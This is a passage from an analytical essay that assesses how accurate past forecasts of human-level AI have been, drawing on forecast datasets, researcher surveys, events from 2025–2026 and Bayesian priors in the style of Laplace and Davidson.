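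The bias matters in this collection because typical lead times and typical gaps between forecasts were both around twenty years. It would hardly matter if the forecasts were centuries old and their lead times short. Armstrong noticed that the failures included no very long lead times, and explained that nobody before the 1990s had given a date more than fifty years away. People who thought AI was very distant tended to call it impossible, so he had no date to record. His explanation answers the objection for very long forecasts but not for medium-length ones. For example, a thirty-year forecast from 1985 was still open in 2012, so it could not appear among the failures.

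Armstrong's explanation also shows why the list leaves out pessimists. Someone who said "never" in 1965 isn't in it. Where a source reported a survey, Armstrong entered only the median answer, so the many researchers who told Michie in 1972 that human-level AI was more than fifty years away don't appear individually either. And until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early, so nobody looking through the list in 2012 could have shown that any date was too late.

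Comparing old forecasts with new ones directly is safer. AI Impacts did this after cleaning the data, which reduced the 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that were not really about general AI, and some that the original researchers seemed to have collected in a biased way. It also added a few they had missed.

AI Impacts also changed how statements were turned into dates. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, so he recorded "within about 100 years" as a forecast of 50 years and "in about 100 years" as 100, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a person had implied that AI was more likely than not. This can date a forecast too late rather than too early, since someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000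 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by the new one.

Forecasts made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The similarity is less surprising because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

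The six forecasts from before 1980, however, all had lead times below the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below it, the probability of all six doing so would be (½)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 per cent. That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but some of the founders worked together and shared theories, so the six forecasts may amount to only three or four separate opinions. These short lead times are still the best evidence in the collection for a shared error, and they fit the earlier account of the 1960s.

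Even if lead times had stayed the same for sixty years, the forecasts could still have been reasonable. AI Impacts thought steady lead times were some evidence that people ignore what is happening around them, but noted that some reasonable expectations produce the same pattern. Someone who gives human-level AI a 3 per cent chance of arriving each year should expect to wait about 23 years for even odds. If a year passes without it and they see no reason to change the 3 per cent, the expected wait is still about 23 years.

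### Whose forecasts get collected

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another through 1990s mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection. His page lists 29 for the remainder, but that would bring the total to 75, so he presumably meant 19.

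This concentration is partly due to who collected the forecasts. Wang and Potter worked for the Singularity Institute, which had created the website where Kruel published most of his interviews, and Yudkowsky had been a prominent member of one of the mailing lists. People with friends in university machine learning departments might have found quite different forecasts. Without looking very hard, Muehlhauser found several that the collection had missed, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, counting answers to surveys, so the 95 dated forecasts in the 2012 collection were a small and peculiar sample.

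The mix of experts in a sample matters because different groups give very different dates. Among forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, who work specifically on general AI, and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians rest on only 13 and 16 people, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had simply made their forecasts earlier. Still, with an 18-year gap, changing the mix of experts could shift the "expert view" by a decade or more.

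Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offered three explanations for why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than others do. They may be subject to the planning fallacy, underestimating how long their own projects will take. They may know something others don't, because they are closer to the work. Or people who already think general AI is near may be more likely to choose it as a career. She could not tell from the data which explanation was right, because all three would produce similar graphs.

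The career explanation must account for at least some of the gap. Suppose a thousand equally sensible students guess how far away general AI is, and their guesses are spread evenly from 10 to 90 years. If only those who guess less than 30 years go into AGI research, the median guess in the field will be about 20 years, compared with 50 for all the students, even if nobody is foolish or dishonest. Agreement among AGI researchers therefore deserves less weight, since a shared belief is part of what brought them into the field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* makes the same point about any field that only its optimists enter.

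People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it than people in the same job who expect it later. AI Impacts looked for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who give a date because someone asks for one. The survey date was later by 23, 11 and 7 years in three comparisons, and earlier by 2 years in a fourth. In three more, it fell within the range that AI Impacts expected from the public statements. AI Impacts estimated the difference at roughly a decade, which seems slightly high because about half the comparisons showed little or no difference. But public statements often name a later year than the one by which the speaker thinks AI is more likely than not, which would make the true difference larger.

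The same selection effect applies to short-range forecasts today. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, reports that forecasts for 2025 made in roughly the previous two years mostly overestimated progress. The reviewer warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress.

Surveys are still subject to selection bias when their respondents are self-selected. In 2009 Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who work on general AI. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the rest worked for companies or independent research organisations. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for an AI that could pass a Turing test: a 10 per cent chance by 2020, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. AI Impacts considered the respondents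 experts, but thought they were probably also highly selected for optimism.

Even this group was much less optimistic than Goertzel, who helped conduct the survey and told an audience that same year that a positive singularity was seven years away if people really tried. Many of these AGI researchers also did not share his belief that a big push would make a large difference. When asked how their dates would change if AGI research received 100 billion dollars (or one billion in some copies of the survey, because of a typing error), they moved their estimates by only a few years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, concluded that the experts doubted massive funding would have much effect, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

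The median respondent in this supposedly optimistic group gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040, a date that may turn out to be too late. The organisers told participants who asked that the test should involve something like an hour of conversation, since chatbots might get through five minutes by trickery. In the Finnish games of 2026, some of which lasted that long, judges were wrong about as often as they were right. If larger tests confirm that result, the median forecast will have been about fourteen years too pessimistic.

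### Why expertise helps so little

Armstrong and Sotala borrowed a list of conditions for good expert judgement from the psychologist James Shanteau. The task matters more than the person. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, soon learn whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts and analyse them objectively. They do badly at one-off problems with no feedback, where they have only their impressions to go on. A weather forecaster who predicts each evening whether it will rain gets feedback hundreds of times a year, whereas most people who forecast human-level AI, a one-off event, get none.

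Armstrong and Sotala thought only one of the conditions on Shanteau's list clearly favoured AI forecasters: people expect them to make some errors. Forecasters can improve their position by building a model, testing it on existing data and making checkable predictions about the next few years. Some did this, but a surprising number relied on their feelings.

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop shows how little expertise in building computers can help people forecast AI. Its organisers included Minsky, McCarthy, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. Their 1955 proposal divided intelligence into separate problems, such as using language and forming abstractions, and they thought that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the organisers were as expert as anyone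 could be at the time and had a well-thought-out plan, but were still badly wrong about the difficulty. They should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, but he was more accurate.

The organisers had learned from plenty of feedback what computers could do with calculation and formal logic, but nobody yet had comparable experience of programming a computer to understand a sentence.

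The need for new ideas makes forecasting harder still. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, because the proof depends on an idea that nobody has had. They at least know exactly what they are trying to prove, while a forecaster of human-level AI may not know which ideas are missing, or how many. Armstrong and Sotala therefore criticised forecasts based only on when computers will match the brain's processing power. Such forecasts assume that everything else is routine work, and few of the forecasters had shown that no new ideas were needed.

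This argument explains why the dates were so scattered, but it doesn't show whether they were too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any timeline forecast, which is more careful than adding twenty years to each one. One of the first readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that people who distrust the experts usually end up trusting their own hunches, which have no better record. The reader recommended widening the range of dates in both directions, to also allow for AI arriving sooner than the experts expect.

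## Have forecasts of AI also been too slow?

Nearly all the wrong forecasts described so far gave dates that were too early. Forecasts of milestones short of human-level AI can already turn out to be too early or too late. AI has reached many of these milestones years before most experts expected, but some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress gave dates that were too early.

### Dates worked out from computing power

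Some forecasters ignored the state of AI programs and asked when computers would match the brain's speed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the retina's work, and multiplied by about 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10<sup>13</sup>. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers were more than a hundred times faster than his estimate for the brain, but nobody had a program that could give one human-level intelligence.

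Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend in 1993, when he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

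Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. In 1999 he expected a thousand-dollar computer to reach this speed by about 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, once people had worked out the software. His figure for the brain is 2,000 times Moravec's. This difference is eleven doublings, or about sixteen years if computing power doubles every eighteen months, so the choice of method can move the date by more than a decade.

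Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, read Kurzweil's book in 2001. In late 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, traces this forecast to two ideas he took from the book, that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg repeated the forecast in October 2023, adding that he would not be surprised if human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2028.

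Legg has since defined the event more precisely. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, a system would have to pass tests of all these tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. Full AGI, which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow minimal AGI by three to six years.

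Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that estimates based on the brain do not measure what building AI requires. He argued that the computing power a mind needs depends on how well its designers understand minds. A poor design might need far more than the brain uses and an excellent one far less, so AI need not arrive when computers match the brain's computing power. He parodied such estimates by pointing out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

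Moravec's date for the supercomputer supports Yudkowsky's objection, because the hardware arrived without human-level AI. But hardware trends still have some use in forecasting. Language models improved largely because companies trained them with more computing power and more data, the two trends Legg chose. His forecast still looks reasonable after fifteen years, while Yudkowsky's own early dates, which relied on a clever design, were wrong.

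The most elaborate forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in 2020. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that she asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for enough computing power to *train* a program as capable as a brain, which takes much more than running one. She combined estimates of the brain's power, the falling price of computing and the growth in spending, and got a median of 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040 because new language models had impressed her, she had overestimated the price of computing in 2020, and she had lowered her bar for what counted. Alexander found her case for the importance of computing power convincing, but he had hoped an explicit model would change less in response to the news.

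Kurzweil's reputation rests partly on a claim that 86 per cent of his predictions come true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. An independent reviewer who graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited put the figure at 7 per cent. Part of the gap must come from how generously each of them read vague predictions, but some predictions were clearly wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and Kurzweil later moved the date to 2029. He tends to assume that any trend he likes is exponential, which is a good reason to distrust him on medicine but a weaker one on computing, where growth was exponential for decades.

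### What the researchers expected

Since 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and compares them with those from 2016. The next survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026.

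| Survey | Even odds by | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

The date came nineteen years closer between 2016 and 2024, so researchers have come to think that the earlier surveys were too slow.

The researchers may not hold these dates firmly, because their answers were inconsistent. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, the date for even odds was 2116, much later than the date for all tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Answers also depended on the form of the question. People asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for a machine that can do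 every task moved thirteen years earlier, but forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Much of the thirteen-year shift may reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT's release rather than a new estimate of the work remaining.

The surveys also asked about particular milestones, and in 2023 Alexander scored those he could judge. From the 2016 survey, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, which is about as good as anyone could hope for. From the 2022 survey, nine had come early and none late.

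The second result looks worse than it is because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late when Alexander scored it. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one AI Impacts found in the list of failed forecasts.

Some of the 2022 survey's other errors are harder to excuse. Respondents had given eight of the nine events less than a 10 per cent chance of happening as early as they did. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away. They expected no program to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had beaten champion players in 2019. Alexander thinks people tend to say that medium-hard things are five to ten years away whenever anyone asks. That happened to be true of many milestones in 2016, but it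 no longer was by 2022.

The researchers' largest errors were probably about mathematics. In 2016 their median forecasts were 2051 for a program that could match the top students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, and 2066 for one that could prove new theorems good enough for the best journals. Respondents in 2022 gave earlier dates, 2027 and 2037. By late 2026 AI systems were producing proofs of famous conjectures, with varying amounts of human help, so 2066 looks about forty years too late.

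Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies announced gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its AI panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

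### Why the opposite correction fails too

Moving every forecast earlier because of these early arrivals would have worked badly for the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these people had some experience in AI, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the forecasters' median answers with the results.

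| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
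| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too cautious on two and too hopeful on one. They underestimated revenue most, and Epoch AI thinks this was only partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted no better than those who expected it later. Forecasting next year's scores seems to be a separate skill from forecasting human-level AI.

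Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people predict events and are scored for accuracy, have changed direction more than once. Alexander followed its date for an AI that could pass the SAT (an American university entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Most of that drop then reversed for no obvious reason, until the date fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google showed that larger models were still improving as expected. Between 2025 and July 2026 it moved later again, to August 2028, although AI was improving quickly. One explanation is that the question's wording requires a single system to meet every condition and somebody to test it, so the date can move later even while the technology advances.

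The AI Futures Project has corrected its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in the scenario's first year. At that rate, AI would take over AI research between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 per cent.

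Meanwhile, in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his own median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a program good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in August.

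The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather keep them than the best human team. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening before 2029, so his date moved by about a year or more. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) mistook the five months for the amount by which the group had moved its own dates.

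METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end most of the case for 2027 disappears. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This does not directly contradict METR's estimate, because it contains little or no data from Anthropic. But benchmark problems are tidier than research, so figures from real work deserve more weight where both exist. *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. It adds that many people who changed their dates in November were only responding to evidence they could have used months before.

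Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Several AI companies spent the autumn discussing one. Unless the forecasters define "substantial" in advance, a miss at the end of 2027 could lead to the same argument as Goertzel's "if we really try".

### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term no longer has legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so Brockman could use it without consequences. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed a few days later that AGI had arrived.

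Their best evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The AGI Society gives Astra's score as 62.7 per cent with standard software that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 per cent with software that kept OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The first score is fairer for comparing models, but the second is a better guide to what Astra can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

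In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies how to evaluate AI, objected that nobody had a definition of AGI stable enough to settle whether it had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and she asked why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

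Legg also rejected the claims, even though they would support his forecast if true. In September he called them premature but was still "comfortable" with even odds of AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. His colleague Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he names 2028 or 2029, but admits that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously.

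The strongest results came in November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed in about six weeks with the company's model Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed both the statement and the proof. Others have since cut it to about 76,000 lines, but ordinary peer review is far behind, and the institute that offers a million dollars for a proof still lists the problem as open. The same month, a physicist developed a theory of quantum gravity with Astra, but it has no check like Lean's, and other physicists dispute it. VentureBeat reports that people still choose the problems and supply the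 first strategies. It also reports that on 25 November Legg moved his date earlier.

Elon Musk said an AI's mathematical proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replies that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere. He adds that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Some readers answered that driverless taxis already carry passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, but LeCun's point about robots is harder to answer.

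*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, tests a single model more patiently. He set a modest standard, which was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. It planned a business as well as a good team of his students would have, but he stopped before finding out whether it could run one. It wrote a promising research paper in less than an hour of his time, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When its work was joyless or missed the point, it could usually fix the problem in minutes, but only after he had pointed it out.

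OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have a similar weakness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. These systems probably still fall short of human-level AI, but they are already far better than most people at some of the hardest mental work, and someone who uses a narrower definition of AGI can reasonably say that it is here.

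That choice affects the verdicts on the open forecasts less than one might expect. It matters most for Legg, who gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. If minimal AGI already exists, it arrived about two years early. If it doesn't exist by the end of 2028, the miss will count only slightly against him. Goertzel's current central date of 2029 is too late if AGI already exists. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 depends on the rules of the Turing test, not on whether AGI exists. Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence, so his range is still open if Brockman is right, but his forecast has come true if Musk is right.

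The researchers' dates would hardly change. They were asked about machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, and one of the tasks in the 2023 survey was wiring a house.

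## What does a missed date say about how hard the problem is?

Simon's date of 1980 and Good's date of 1978 both passed without human-level AI, but the two misses are mostly one piece of evidence, because the same two decades without success disproved both forecasts. As with Turing's forecast, how long people have worked on the problem without succeeding matters most. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, to work out how much this should count.

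### What years of failure can rule out

Suppose that in any year before human-level AI exists, the chance that someone builds it is 10 per cent if the problem is easy and 1 per cent if it is hard. A person who has no idea which is true gives each possibility a probability of 50 per cent.

If the problem is easy, the chance of ten years without success is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.349. If it is hard, the chance is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 0.904. Because the two possibilities started out equal, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of "easy" as its share of the total:

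0.349 / (0.349 + 0.904) = 0.28

The same sum for longer periods gives the figures below. The 64 years run from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2020.

| Years without success | Probability of "easy" | Probability of "hard" | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 87% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.0% |

Simon's 1960 forecast fits the "easy" view, since a 10 per cent chance of success each year gives an 88 per cent chance within twenty years. Anyone who had been undecided should have mostly given up this view by 1980 and almost completely given it up by 2020.

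Failure is much weaker evidence of how hard the problem is, once "easy" has been ruled out. Suppose the yearly chance of success is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of 64 years without success is 53 per cent at the higher chance and 94 per cent at the lower, so someone who began with equal weights should now put 36 per cent on the higher chance and 64 per cent on the lower. That is a modest shift, even though the two chances imply very different waits. Reaching even odds of success takes 69 years at 1 per cent a year and almost 700 at 0.1 per cent. It would take about 670 years of failure to separate these two chances as firmly as 64 years of failure separated "easy" from "hard".

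### Laplace's rule

A real forecaster has to consider every possible yearly chance, not just two. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021, provides a way to do this. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, research and computing power have gone into AI, and that AGI does not yet exist. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will exist by the end of 2036.

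Davidson began with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule starts by treating every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability of one more failure after those is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

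After the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. To find the chance of sixteen more failures, we multiply the yearly figures:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. This gives about an 80 per cent chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and so about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by then.

Davidson thought this was much too high, because the rule starts out too optimistic in 1956 and 64 failures don't lower its estimate enough. With no failures yet, it gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and even McCarthy allowed himself a decade in 1963. The rule also gives the first attempt a 50 per cent chance however short the attempt is, so counting in months instead of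 years raises the chance of success within ten years from 91 to 99 per cent.

### Davidson's general rule

Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/*k*, which is the chance of success they would have given the first year of AI research before seeing any failure. In Laplace's rule, *k* is 2.

The forecaster must also decide how quickly to give up that first estimate. Davidson measures this in "virtual successes", imaginary observations made before the real ones began. One virtual success with a first-trial probability of 1/300 means reasoning as if one had already watched 300 years of research and seen AGI arrive in one of them. Each real failure then adds a year to the total, so after *n* failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*k* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure as before, we get the chance of success within the next *m* years:

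*m* / (*k* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

For Laplace's rule, with *k* = 2, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/81, the same 20 per cent. Davidson preferred a *k* of 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 per cent. The last column of the table applies the formula from the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by then, so *n* is 70 and *m* is 10.

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 |
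|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

For someone who started with Laplace's rule, the failures up to 2020 cut the yearly chance of AGI to a thirty-third of what it was, but for someone who started at 1/1000 they barely change it. Davidson concluded that these failures can't by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent. Anyone whose estimate is much lower must have thought before the research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on other evidence. Sceptics who cite the missed forecasts must therefore have other reasons for most of their scepticism.

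With Davidson's preferred value, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 per cent in 2020 to 2.6 per cent in 2026, mainly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The six extra years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. In those years language models passed Turing tests and helped to prove famous conjectures, but the formula counts each year as a failure like any other, because Davidson designed it to ignore what AI systems can do.

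He intended the result as a starting point that people should adjust for such evidence. In 2021 he thought the adjustment for the next few years should be downwards, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it should clearly be upwards, so 2.6 per cent is not a sensible forecast for 2036, but the figure does show how little we can learn from the failures alone.

The number of virtual successes has little effect on Davidson's estimate within the range he preferred. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/200 if we use one virtual success, to 1/110 if we use ten and to 1/1100 if we use a tenth of one. Davidson found the last two reductions unreasonable and preferred to use between a half and one virtual success. Within that range, his estimate for *k* = 300 varies only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent.

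The other choice is when to start counting. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2 per cent. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then counted as only about 140 to 220 modern ones, and the estimate was about 3 per cent.

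### Counting researchers and computing power

AI research in 1960 involved a few people and very weak computers, so it seems odd to count a year of it the same as a year in 2020. Davidson therefore also tried counting research effort rather than years.

In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he had no idea whether AGI would take thousands of researcher-years or billions, and on that view going from 1,000 to 2,000 is as promising as going from a million to two million. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3 per cent a year, while the number of AI papers had lately grown by about 11 per cent. Each year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years and the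 next sixteen as about 40:

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 0.08

This doubles the estimate to 8 per cent. Faster growth means more past failures as well as more future chances, but with a *k* of 300 the extra failures lower the estimate less than the extra chances raise it.

In another version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This raises the central estimate to 15 per cent, because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. The figure is also high because Davidson gave half the weight to models that exclude the failures of the 1960s, since they count trials only from when developers could afford roughly enough computing power to run a human brain for two weeks.

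There is a good case for giving the early failures less weight, since failure on weak machines is little evidence of what better ones could do, as Papert argued against Dreyfus. This doesn't excuse the early forecasts, because the forecasters should have considered whether their machines were powerful enough. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, however, even starting the count in 2000 raises the calendar-year estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent, because the older failures had so little effect on it.

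Davidson's combined estimate gave 30 per cent of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the failures. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent depending on the choices, and only a 20 per cent chance by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent.

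Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated guide to the model, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 per cent. This appears to be a slip. His guess was 1/300, or a third of one per cent, which implies a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

### Should failure make us think AGI is impossible?

If AGI is impossible, then failure every year is exactly what we should expect. If it is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row depends on the first-trial probability. For *k* = 300 it is 299/363, or about 82 per cent. Someone who began with a 10 per cent belief that AGI is impossible should therefore now believe it with a probability of

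0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.82) = 0.12

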